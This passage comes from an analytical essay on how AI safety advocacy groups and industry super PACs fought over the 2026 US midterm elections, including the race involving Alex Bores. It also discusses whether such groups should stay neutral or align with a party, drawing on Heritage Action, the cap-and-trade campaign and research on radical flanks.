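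By contrast, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, wanted Congress to act as soon as possible. The government had recently improvised a response to a frontier AI problem using powers of doubtful legality, and the company involved had received no due process. LawAI thought waiting for a better bill risked more responses like this.

The groups in this dispute don't divide neatly into partisan and nonpartisan. ARI opposed a bill that had three Republican and three Democratic supporters, so it wasn't taking a party's side. But several of the partners it named, including Public Citizen, Demand Progress and Massachusetts Indivisible, are progressive, and a Republican official could easily have seen the campaign as left-wing. Encode was also part of this broad coalition, even though Leicht had recommended it the year before as a model of narrow advocacy.

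Leicht conceded that the bill would almost certainly have failed anyway. It had not been formally introduced by the day after its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). He worried more about how the next member of Congress would react. A Democrat who cares about AI safety but is willing to compromise on preemption has now seen a prominent safety group run advertisements against a colleague who tried it. She may keep her ideas to herself, or consult the safety groups before she agrees on terms with a Republican.

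## What happened when safety groups entered the 2026 elections?

Public First Action was the largest pro-regulation group in the 2026 elections, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, lead the 501(c)(4) nonprofit. The two wanted to help candidates who favor stricter AI rules without becoming an arm of either party, so they paired the nonprofit with separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans.

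Their main opponent, Leading the Future, had launched with the same structure a few months earlier, in August 2025. HR NEWS (2026) and Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a database of campaign filings, describe how the two networks are organized.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Stronger AI safeguards | Light regulation under one federal rulebook that overrides state laws |
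| **Leaders** | Brad Carson (Democrat), Chris Stewart (Republican) | Josh Vlasto (Democrat), Zac Moffatt (Republican) |
| **Nonprofit** | Public First Action | Build American AI |
| **Super PAC for Democrats** | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Think Big |
| **Super PAC for Republicans** | Defending Our Values | American Mission |

A Republican candidate can more easily accept help from a committee run by a former Republican congressman than from one that also pays for Democrats' advertisements. Having separate committees for each party works best in primaries, where a network can choose between two Republicans without helping either party against the other. In Florida's 25th district, the safety network Public First backed Scott Singer in the Republican primary, while the industry network Leading the Future backed the incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, in the Democratic primary. In a general election,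 a network has to help one party against the other or stay out.

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller pro-regulation super PAC, launched in June 2026. Democratic organizers founded it with money from tech workers, and it has no Republican arm. It campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety rules.

### Who paid, and how much?

The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to filings that Fortune reviewed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network had raised more than $75 million by June 2026, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). Larger figures also circulated, including $140 million in commitments, but commitments can fall through. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million but backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to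 the network's role in a New York primary.

Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, about a quarter, in February, and it gave another $20 million in July. Scripps News (2026) attributes half of the $80 million to Anthropic, apparently by counting the July gift in Anthropic's share but not in the total.

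Early reports, such as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), described Anthropic's first gift as money for candidates. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had forbidden that use. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier reports, and Anthropic disclosed the restriction only when Transformer asked about the ban on political contributions by government contractors. When Anthropic (2026) announced its July gift, it said neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election.

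A restricted gift can still let a group spend more on elections. A 501(c)(4) can usually devote just under half of its spending to election work. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. It can also be hard to distinguish public education from election work. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. Such an advertisement may not count as election work, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

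Anthropic's staff gave about $3.2 million of their own money to the network's lead super PAC, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's database. The network's Democratic arm received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in the second quarter alone, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Public First Action is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name the donors behind that money.

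Reports of what the two networks spent differ widely. Sledge (2026) analyzed federal filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of that, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. That leaves $23.3 million for Public First, which matches the total in Citation Needed's database shortly before it began spending on the general election.

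| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| **Primaries** | $23.3 million | $27.4 million |
| **General election, to October 26** | $1.1 million | $7.4 million |
| **Total reported after the election** | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |

The figure in the last row comes from Public First itself, as reported by Bloomberg in NDTV Profit. It is about $39 million more than the filings show up to late October, and may include issue advertising, state races, grants to other committees and spending in the final week. The filings are a safer basis for comparing the networks, and they show that Leading the Future spent more on federal candidates. But ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), summarizing a Politico investigation, counts everyone on each side and gives a higher total for pro-regulation groups ($44.4 million) than for the industry's supporters ($27.9 million).

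### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier AI. He ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the sitting Democrat was retiring. In November 2025 Leading the Future made him its first target and promised to oppose other politicians who got in the industry's way.

In March, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported a poll, supplied by Public First Action, that put Bores at 20 percent, one point ahead of another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. By then Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million attacking Bores, and pro-safety groups had spent about $600,000 supporting him. Much more money followed. Lasher had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. On June 23,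 Lasher won with about 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35.

By all accounts, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Figures for the other side's spending range from $12 million in Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* to $19 million in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

| Reported support for Bores | Whose spending it describes | Reported by |
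|---|---|---|
| **About $12 million** | Public First's network, just after the primary | Politico |
| **$13.2 million** | Public First's network, from later filings | Citation Needed |
| **About $15 million** | Public First | NDTV Profit, Stan |
| **$18 million to $19 million** | All the pro-safety super PACs together | Politico, Rogelberg |

Most of the disagreement disappears when Public First is counted separately from its allies. The $13.2 million figure also fits Sledge's finding that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, since Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million of that. The reports of $15 million don't explain why their figure is nearly $2 million higher than $13.2 million. Rogelberg's headline presents the race as a fight between two companies, but Anthropic had barred its gift from being used in elections, and the OpenAI money came from Brockman personally.

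### Who won in New York?

Leading the Future had set out to keep Bores out of Congress, and he lost. But its statement on election night didn't mention his name, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate that way.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the safety group Encode, thinks the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory," because it showed how much money the safety movement could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, replied that people only need to spin when they don't succeed.

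Calvin is right about the timing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the attacks, because Bores also became better known by campaigning and his allies eventually outspent his attackers by more than two to one. The March poll is better evidence that the early attacks hadn't ruined his chances, though it came from his supporters and his one-point lead was too small to mean much. After that, Lasher gained about 20 points and Bores about 15. The pro-Bores spending may have prevented a larger defeat, but it wasn't enough for him to keep up with Lasher.

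Who won the seat mattered less to AI policy than the spending suggests. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on new data centers. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, thought it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher promised to take no cues from either of the "two big AI companies" on protecting children, jobs or the environment.

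If both likely winners would vote for much the same laws, the race mattered mainly as a message to other politicians. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted legislators to expect an attack if they pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to expect help. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a frontier AI bill would have reason to expect both, given Bores's defeat and the money raised for him.

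### What happened in November?

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 of them won (59 percent), according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future backed 48, and 41 of them won (85 percent), with two races still uncalled. Many of its winners ran in safe seats and had little record on AI.

The networks had looked more alike in July. By then, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to a CNBC article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Carson planned for Public First to spend in 50 to 60 races by November, but it ended up with 17 congressional candidates.

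The Republicans Public First backed did worse than the Democrats it backed, according to UA.News, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Some individual results fit this description, but they cover only part of the list of 17. Those results come partly from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

| Candidate | Party | What Public First spent | Result |
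|---|---|---|---|
| **Alex Bores**, New York | Democrat | $13.2 million | Lost primary |
| **Scott Wiener**, California | Democrat | $3 million, through another committee | Won |
| **Valerie Foushee**, North Carolina | Democrat | $1.6 million in the primary | Won |
| **Manny Rutinel**, Colorado | Democrat | $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| **Rhett Marques**, Alabama | Republican | $960,000 in the primary | Lost |
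| **Scott Singer**, Florida | Republican | $857,000 in the primary | Lost |
| **Pete Ricketts**, Nebraska | Republican | $263,000 in the primary | Won |

Two of the winners, Wiener and Rutinel, had written major state AI bills. Public First can therefore claim it helped send experienced advocates of regulation to Congress, though both were Democrats.

The network looks more Democratic by total spending than by its choice of candidates. By late October it had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. Excluding its support for Bores, Public First spent only $2.4 million on Democrats and nearly three times as much on Republicans, in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress.

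Leading the Future lost most of its larger bets on competitive seats. Its Republican arm (American Mission) and a linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, according to Stan, or about $4.1 million, according to White and Bloomberg. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, though Trump had carried the state by 18 points. The network also spent more than $500,000 each on two other Republicans who lost, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. When Buckhout won her primary in March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described her district as so Republican that her election was all but guaranteed.

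Guardrails Alliance campaigned against Buckhout, Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and all three lost. The national swing toward Democrats might explain the first two losses, but it can't easily explain Gomez's. Guardrails also gave $300,000 in support to the woman who beat him.

### Why win rates don't measure influence

A network can get a high win rate by choosing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied. A spokesman claimed Fairshake had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its side won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money went to candidates who lost.

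Leading the Future's record could arise the same way. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 40 percent chance. It should expect 38 wins from the first group and about three from the second, or 41 out of 48, even if its advertisements don't change a single vote. A network can also change results and still lose most of its races. If it backs ten outsiders and raises each one's chance from 20 percent to 40, it should expect only four wins, two of them because of its support.

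Party also matters. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, and it did so again in 2026. These losses are therefore weak evidence of whether Republican voters dislike AI safety, or whether voters in general dislike candidates backed by the AI industry. The exit poll on data centers doesn't answer either question.

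The November results are also a poor measure of whether the spending worked, because most of the money went into primaries. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Public First spent $960,000 to help Marques beat other Republicans, and he did. His loss to a Democrat in November doesn't show that this primary spending failed.

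Sledge's sources think the industry avoided close races because AI had become unpopular. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports instead that Leading the Future considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. The design of both networks also gave them a reason to avoid close general elections, where spending means helping one party win seats from the other.

Even when a group's spending helps a candidate win, it may not change policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida. He then supported state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails" after he won. Public First could have the same trouble with the winners it backed, particularly those it chose because they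 were likely to win.

### What would be better evidence?

Researchers could use forecasts or betting markets to estimate each candidate's chances before a network began spending, then compare the results with those of similar candidates of the same party who got no help. That would remove much of the effect of safe seats and the national swing. The comparison would still need many races, since a few upsets can change the average for a list of 17.

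A network could run a stronger test by randomly choosing which postal districts get its mail or online advertisements, then comparing how the districts voted. Public First could also test whether a message about AI safety works better than one about housing or prices. These tests would measure only votes. To measure influence over laws, researchers would have to follow what members of Congress do after the election, including which AI bills they sponsor, how they vote on preemption and whether they act differently from similar members who got no money.

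The networks' threats and promises are harder to study because they influence politicians who never receive money. Researchers could compare legislators who planned to run for Congress with colleagues who didn't, before and after Leading the Future named Bores as a target. If only those planning to run stopped sponsoring AI bills, the threat probably deterred them.

### Did entering elections backfire?

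Electoral spending may provoke the other side to spend more, and in this case each side could blame the other. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws, and Public First was an explicit response to Leading the Future. Public First Action raised $20 million in about ten days around the New York primary, which its organizers attributed to anger at the campaign against Bores.

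The industry's network didn't respond with another large attack. It lost Brockman's second donation, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, distanced himself in October. It kept more than $20 million unspent and says it will return in 2028. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. The network's restraint was better for the safety groups than an escalating contest, but it was not entirely their doing, because AI was becoming less popular at the same time. Meta-funded super PACs still had $65 million ready for state races, where Public First's success in Congress would offer little protection.

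The $13.2 million spent on Bores was more than half of Public First's reported spending up to late October, and about two-thirds of the $20 million a year that a former Center for AI Policy employee guessed went to all direct advocacy on AI safety. Some of Public First's donors might never have paid for lobbying or research, so some of that money may not have been available for other uses.

Another worry was that candidates would avoid AI to escape an attack. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tech regulation, accused Leading the Future of trying to scare them off the subject, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Candidates already committed to AI regulation didn't back down. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, refused White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticized AI super PACs in his campaign and won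 his primary for the state senate. ynet reports that Democratic campaigns aired no ads mentioning data centers between 2020 and 2024 but 659 in this election cycle. Most of the attention to AI went to data centers, though, and nobody can count the legislators who privately decided not to write a frontier AI bill.

Critics also accuse safety groups of serving Anthropic. Citation Needed reports the charge that the company favors policies that would help its business, and HR NEWS notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic replies that its money pays for education and policy work, not campaigns. It also supports rules that would bind it, including independent evaluation of its models and government power to block dangerous ones. Those rules could still hurt weaker rivals more, so the reply doesn't refute the charge.

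Public First was slow to correct politicians' mistaken belief that Anthropic's money could pay for campaigns. In Transformer's view, the group benefited from this belief because it looked like a match for Leading the Future without having to spend as much. But the belief also made Public First look like Anthropic's political arm. A group that warns officials about corporate influence has an especially strong reason to correct such a mistake quickly.

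The effect on charities that stayed out of the elections is much less clear. A charity that praised the RAISE Act in Manhattan shortly before the June primary would have taken a greater legal risk than usual, because the law's author was a candidate. Officials might also blame an uninvolved institute for what Public First did, particularly if the two share donors or former staff. However, Zhang doubted that endorsements do much harm to other experts unless a famous journal makes them.

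Public First's paired design offers charities some protection because members of both parties owe it something. Guardrails Alliance offers them less protection. After the election, its founder, Shaunna Thomas, blamed "the Trump administration and Republicans" for siding with the tech industry. A Republican aide who hears AI safety advocates say this may be less likely to trust a neutral institute's briefing on the same subject, regardless of who paid for the advertisements.

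## Should each group do both, or should groups specialize?

A research institute that briefs both parties and a super PAC that funds candidates can work for the same cause, or one organization can try to do both jobs. An example with invented numbers shows when each arrangement makes sense.

Suppose a neutral group has an influence of 4 with either party's officials, while an aligned group has 8 with its own party's officials and 1 with the other party's. When one party governs alone, only its officials matter. If the aligned group's party governs for a share *p* of the time, the group's average influence is 8*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 7*p*. This is more than 4 when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. If the two parties govern equally often, the aligned group averages 4.5, slightly more than the neutral group's 4. But if the neutral group's influence were 5, the break-even point would rise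 to about 57 percent, so a small error in estimating that influence could lead a group to choose the wrong strategy.

But American parties rarely govern alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and after the 2026 midterms a Republican president faces a Democratic Congress. If a law needs both parties, a group's influence with the less friendly party limits what it can achieve. By that measure, an aligned group has an influence of 1 and a neutral group has 4. Two groups aligned with opposite parties can achieve much more together than either could alone. The table compares pairs of groups, assuming that the two groups' influence with each party can be added together.

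| Pair of groups | Influence with Democrats | Influence with Republicans | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two neutral** | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **One neutral, one Democratic** | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| **One Democratic, one Republican** | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Together, the two opposed partisan groups have only slightly more influence than two neutral groups. Two neutral groups might duplicate each other's work, which would favor the partisans. But the partisans might disagree about what the bill should contain, or officials might discover that the same donor funds both. If that discovery cut each partisan group's influence with its own party from 8 to 6, the pair's total with each party would fall from 9 to 7, and two neutral groups would be the better choice. When a law needs support from both parties, adding an advocate on only one side does little to help it pass.

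### One organization with two arms

A charity can set up a campaigning affiliate instead of leaving advocacy to others. The Heritage Foundation did this in 2010 with Heritage Action, a 501(c)(4) that lobbies, organizes conservative activists and scores members of Congress on their votes. The foundation could keep receiving tax-deductible donations while the affiliate pressured legislators.

Legislators didn't always treat the Heritage Foundation and its advocacy affiliate, Heritage Action, as separate. In 2013, House Republicans split food stamps from the farm bill, as Heritage had urged, but Heritage Action still told members to vote against the remaining farm programs. The Republican Study Committee, a caucus of conservative House members, responded by barring the foundation's staff from its weekly meetings, which cut the foundation's researchers off from some of their closest allies.

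That autumn, Heritage Action campaigned to deny funding to President Barack Obama's health care law. Part of the government shut down for 16 days. The affiliate could evidently affect how Republicans behaved, but the law survived. The Heritage Foundation recovered well enough to help staff Donald Trump's presidential transition in 2016, but it had always been a conservative institution. A neutral institute with a campaigning affiliate could lose access to both parties and would have no natural allies to return to.

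### What the cap-and-trade campaign lacked

Groups that only negotiate privately face a different risk. In 2007, business leaders and large environmental organizations launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to push for a cap-and-trade law, which would limit total carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit within that limit. The law's prospects looked good, since both major presidential candidates in 2008 had supported some version of cap and trade.

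In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) investigated why the campaign failed. She writes that USCAP published a carefully negotiated blueprint in January 2009, and the House passed a bill that June by 219 votes to 212. Supporters needed some Republican votes in the Senate, because many Democrats from states that depended on coal or oil were unlikely to help. But Republicans who had once favored limits on carbon, including John McCain, withdrew their support, and the Senate's Democratic leader gave up in July 2010.

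USCAP lobbied for a bill, so it was not neutral, but like many technocratic groups, it assumed that officials would accept a reasonable solution once experts and the affected companies had worked one out. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) reports Skocpol's criticism that the coalition concentrated on making deals in Congress instead of energizing its political base, and relied on businesses to deliver Republican votes. Opponents filled town hall meetings with protesters and bought advertisements aimed at senators. Conservative activists and donors were also pushing the Republican Party to the right, so a senator who compromised had more to fear from them than to gain from USCAP's companies.

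Skocpol compares this campaign with the one for health care reform, which the same Congress passed. Health reformers had built a broad coalition, while climate reformers put their resources into private bargains and media advertising. But the health care law passed without any Republican votes, and the climate campaign could have done the same only by winning over reluctant Democrats. The difference in organizing therefore may not explain the different results.

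Supporters of cap and trade disputed Skocpol's account, and she replied to two of them in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*. Joe Romm, of the Center for American Progress, insisted the bill had 51 votes in the Senate and that Obama could have forced Congress to use reconciliation, a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority. Skocpol answered that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out that procedure for climate legislation. Eric Pooley, of the Environmental Defense Fund, suggested a loss sometimes reflects poor execution, not a bad plan. Skocpol thought the evidence against the plan was overwhelming, but it is hard to tell from a single failure whether the plan or its execution was at fault.

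Other environmentalists blamed the recession, or blamed Obama for putting health care first. Skocpol points out that these explanations conflict, since blaming the recession implies that the campaign should never have started in 2009, while blaming Obama implies that it nearly succeeded. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *The Politics of America's Fight against Global Warming*, the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charitable foundation, commissioned her report. The fund had an interest in her diagnosis, since the report includes advice on where philanthropic money should go.

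Skocpol proposed building a center-left alliance that included unions, churches and community groups, rather than returning to bipartisan bargaining. She wanted the alliance to press Democratic senators to weaken the 60-vote rule. She also thought the policy should give people a benefit they would notice, such as annual checks funded by 75 to 80 percent of carbon tax revenue.

If she is right, a frontier AI bill that experts and developers negotiate in private could fail as soon as one party's activists turn against it. But AI groups may not need to build their public support on the left. Most voters in both parties want more AI regulation, and reporting rules for a few developers wouldn't raise household energy bills the way a carbon limit might.

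### When a radical group helps a moderate one

Public campaigners can also change how people see the quieter groups that share their cause. Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A moderate group may seem reasonable compared with the radicals, or people may blame it for what the radicals do.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two experiments with 2,772 Americans. Participants read about an activist group whose tactics and demands varied at random, then about a moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the radical activists blocked traffic and threw animal blood on delivery trucks. In the climate experiment, they damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

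| Rating of the moderate group | After reading about peaceful activists | After reading about radical activists |
|---|---|---|
| **Support, animal rights (7-point scale)** | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| **Support, climate (100-point scale)** | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| **Willingness to act for it, climate (100-point scale)** | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Radical tactics made the activists who used them less popular but slightly increased support for the moderate group, by about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

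Radical demands had little effect. The moderate climate group was no more popular alongside activists who wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year than alongside activists who wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years. Groups such as PauseAI make radical demands but use mostly peaceful tactics, so these experiments give little reason to expect that calls for a pause will make incident reporting look moderate.

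Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method made them more likely to find a benefit, because participants read about both groups within a few minutes. Over a longer period, people might remember only that climate activists had thrown stones.

Social Change Lab looked for the same effect during a real campaign. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after, and the share who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

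COP27, a United Nations climate conference, took place at the same time and could explain the overall rise. It explains the link with awareness less well, because people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. But some people may have followed environmental news more closely that week and learned more about both groups. Respondents also answered questions about the two groups together, which may have made them seem more different.

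*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint on a larger experiment with 8,001 French citizens, reports that disruptive protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. They also reduced support for climate policies, and more extreme protests reduced it further. Two smaller studies, described in Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), found that extreme protests hurt the activists' own image but not support for the wider cause.

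The audience's politics may explain some of these differences. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) compared Last Generation, which blocked roads, with Fridays for Future, which mainly held authorized demonstrations. The study used a language model to classify opinions in 2,376 German news articles and about 225,000 reader comments. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favorable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7 percent at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5 percent at right-leaning ones.

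These effects didn't last. Over longer periods, left-leaning commenters' support for Fridays for Future rose with coverage of Last Generation, but only half as fast as it rose with coverage of Fridays for Future itself. People who write comments aren't typical readers, and the American experiments found no clear party difference. Still, an AI group that depends on skeptical Republicans has more reason to fear radical allies than one that works mainly with sympathetic Democrats.

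Opponents can also connect groups that have tried to stay apart. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes how Conservative ministers linked Just Stop Oil to the Labour Party, which also wanted to ban new oil and gas licenses. One minister called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil," although Labour's leader had called the activists "pathetic." Conservative voters turned against the ban in the summer of 2023. Berglund and colleagues think the government's message, not the protests, changed their minds. By February 2025, public opinion had returned to roughly its earlier level, and Labour had won power and kept its policy.

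AI safety groups may be easier to confuse with one another than climate groups. Social Change Lab suspects that radical tactics help moderates most in large movements, where people can tell the groups apart. AI safety is a small field in which many groups share donors, though committee aides who know the groups may distinguish them better than voters do. In addition, these studies tested disruptive protest, so they can't show whether a super PAC makes a neutral institute look more reasonable or more partisan.

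### Many groups or one coalition?

The same question arises over money. In his July 2026 essay, Leicht predicts that many employees of AI companies will become very rich when those companies go public, and that some will spend heavily on AI policy. He worries that most of the money will pass through a few organizations that already share tactics and allies. He would like to see "an AI safety PAC in every backyard."

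His main reason is that politicians differ in whose help they can accept, so no single organization could credibly approach them all. A dissident Republican might meet a donor who cares about AI safety, but not one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A moderate who likes the technology industry might support a narrow rule for frontier models but avoid the usual pro-regulation groups. A left-wing populist might campaign on the dangers of AI but refuse to work with anyone connected to the companies.

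Leicht also thinks that nobody yet knows which policy or message will work best, so rival groups should test different ones. He expects a single recognizable cluster of donors to attract more opposition. When only two networks compete, each has a reason to attack whomever the other supports, as happened to Alex Bores in New York.

Leicht also sets out the case for concentration. On this view, Democrats will lead on technology regulation and can't win elections while opposing labor unions, child safety groups and public opinion, so donors should fund one strategy that these allies accept. A single coalition also has an advantage in negotiation, because the sponsor of a frontier AI bill can expect its support if she satisfies it. With many separate groups, she might satisfy several and still face hostile advertisements from another. Leicht accepts that his own approach would lead to such conflicts.

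He replies that extra money achieves less and less once a group has found a persuasive message and a few politicians willing to use it. After that, most of the money goes toward trying to win elections, and about $19 million wasn't enough to elect Bores. One defeat can't establish how much campaign spending usually achieves, but it does illustrate the danger of betting so heavily on one candidate, as Public First did.

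Having many groups reduces risk only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose five groups each have a 20 percent chance of finding a message that wins over an important faction in Congress. If their chances are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If they all depend on the same donors, and one scandal or mistaken assumption would make them all fail, that chance could be as low as 20 percent. Public First's paired super PACs speak to different parties but belong to one network, so they spread the risk less than two unrelated groups would.

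Winning over one faction is also much easier than passing a law. Journalists told Skocpol that environmental organizations were badly divided, and she wanted the organizations to build alliances before the next opportunity in Congress. She warned that a few large organizations couldn't write a bill and then simply invite everyone else to support it. AI safety groups could follow both her advice and Leicht's by recruiting supporters separately and negotiating a common position on particular bills. They would still have to compromise, and Leicht notes that the experienced political operatives such groups need don't usually let donors dictate their tactics.

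### Which choices can a group take back?

A neutral group can endorse a bill or a candidate at any time, though the experiment on *Nature* suggested that its first endorsement may damage trust in it more than later ones. A group known as partisan can't become neutral just by announcing it, because officials remember whom it supported. The trust experiments didn't test whether a group can win trust back, so nobody knows how long recovery takes.

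This difference can make waiting valuable. Take the groups with influence of 4, 8 and 1 again, and suppose a group is planning for two Congresses. There is a 50 percent chance that the party it might join will be able to pass laws alone in both, and a 50 percent chance that it won't in either. The group will learn which is true after the first Congress.

| Plan | Average influence, first Congress | Average influence, second Congress |
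|---|---|---|
| **Align now** | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Stay neutral throughout** | 4 | 4 |
| **Stay neutral, then decide** | 4 | 6 |

A group that waits can align with the party if the party can legislate alone, which gives the group an influence of 8, and otherwise stay neutral and keep its 4. Its influence in the second Congress therefore averages 6. Waiting lowers its influence by 0.5 in the first Congress and raises it by 1.5 in the second, so the group should wait if it values influence in the second Congress more than a third as much as influence in the first. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous very soon might value later influence less than that.

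The calculation also assumes that a latecomer immediately becomes as influential as an established ally. Leicht doubts that new political groups can do this. He thinks they need a record in Washington, respected senior staff and time to test their messages. A neutral group that takes a side may therefore need years to become useful to that side. If a latecomer has an influence of only 6 with its new party, the average for the second Congress falls from 6 to 5, and waiting is better only if the second Congress matters more than the first.

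A group can shorten the delay without committing itself by hiring former aides from both parties, testing messages and setting up a 501(c)(4) before it needs one. Donors have more freedom than any single group because they can fund a new institute if an existing one loses its reputation for neutrality. That works only if officials don't see the new institute as the old one under another name.

Delay can also mean missing the best chance to pass a law. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, an essay from early 2026, Leicht predicted a short opportunity after the new Congress takes office in 2027. He expected it to close when the presidential primary season begins, around the end of that year, because candidates would then rather campaign on AI than settle it. He warned that unprepared safety advocates might support laws that achieve little and confirm a reputation for favoring any regulation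 at all. He was right that Bores would probably lose, but his larger forecast about Congress has not been tested yet.

If Leicht is right, a group that stays quiet about legislation throughout 2027 may protect its reputation only to find that Congress has stopped passing AI laws. It would lose much less by waiting to decide whether to side with a party, because with a Republican president and a Democratic Congress, any AI law passed that year will almost certainly need support from both parties. A group could campaign for the frontier AI bill in 2027 and wait until 2028 to decide whether to back candidates.
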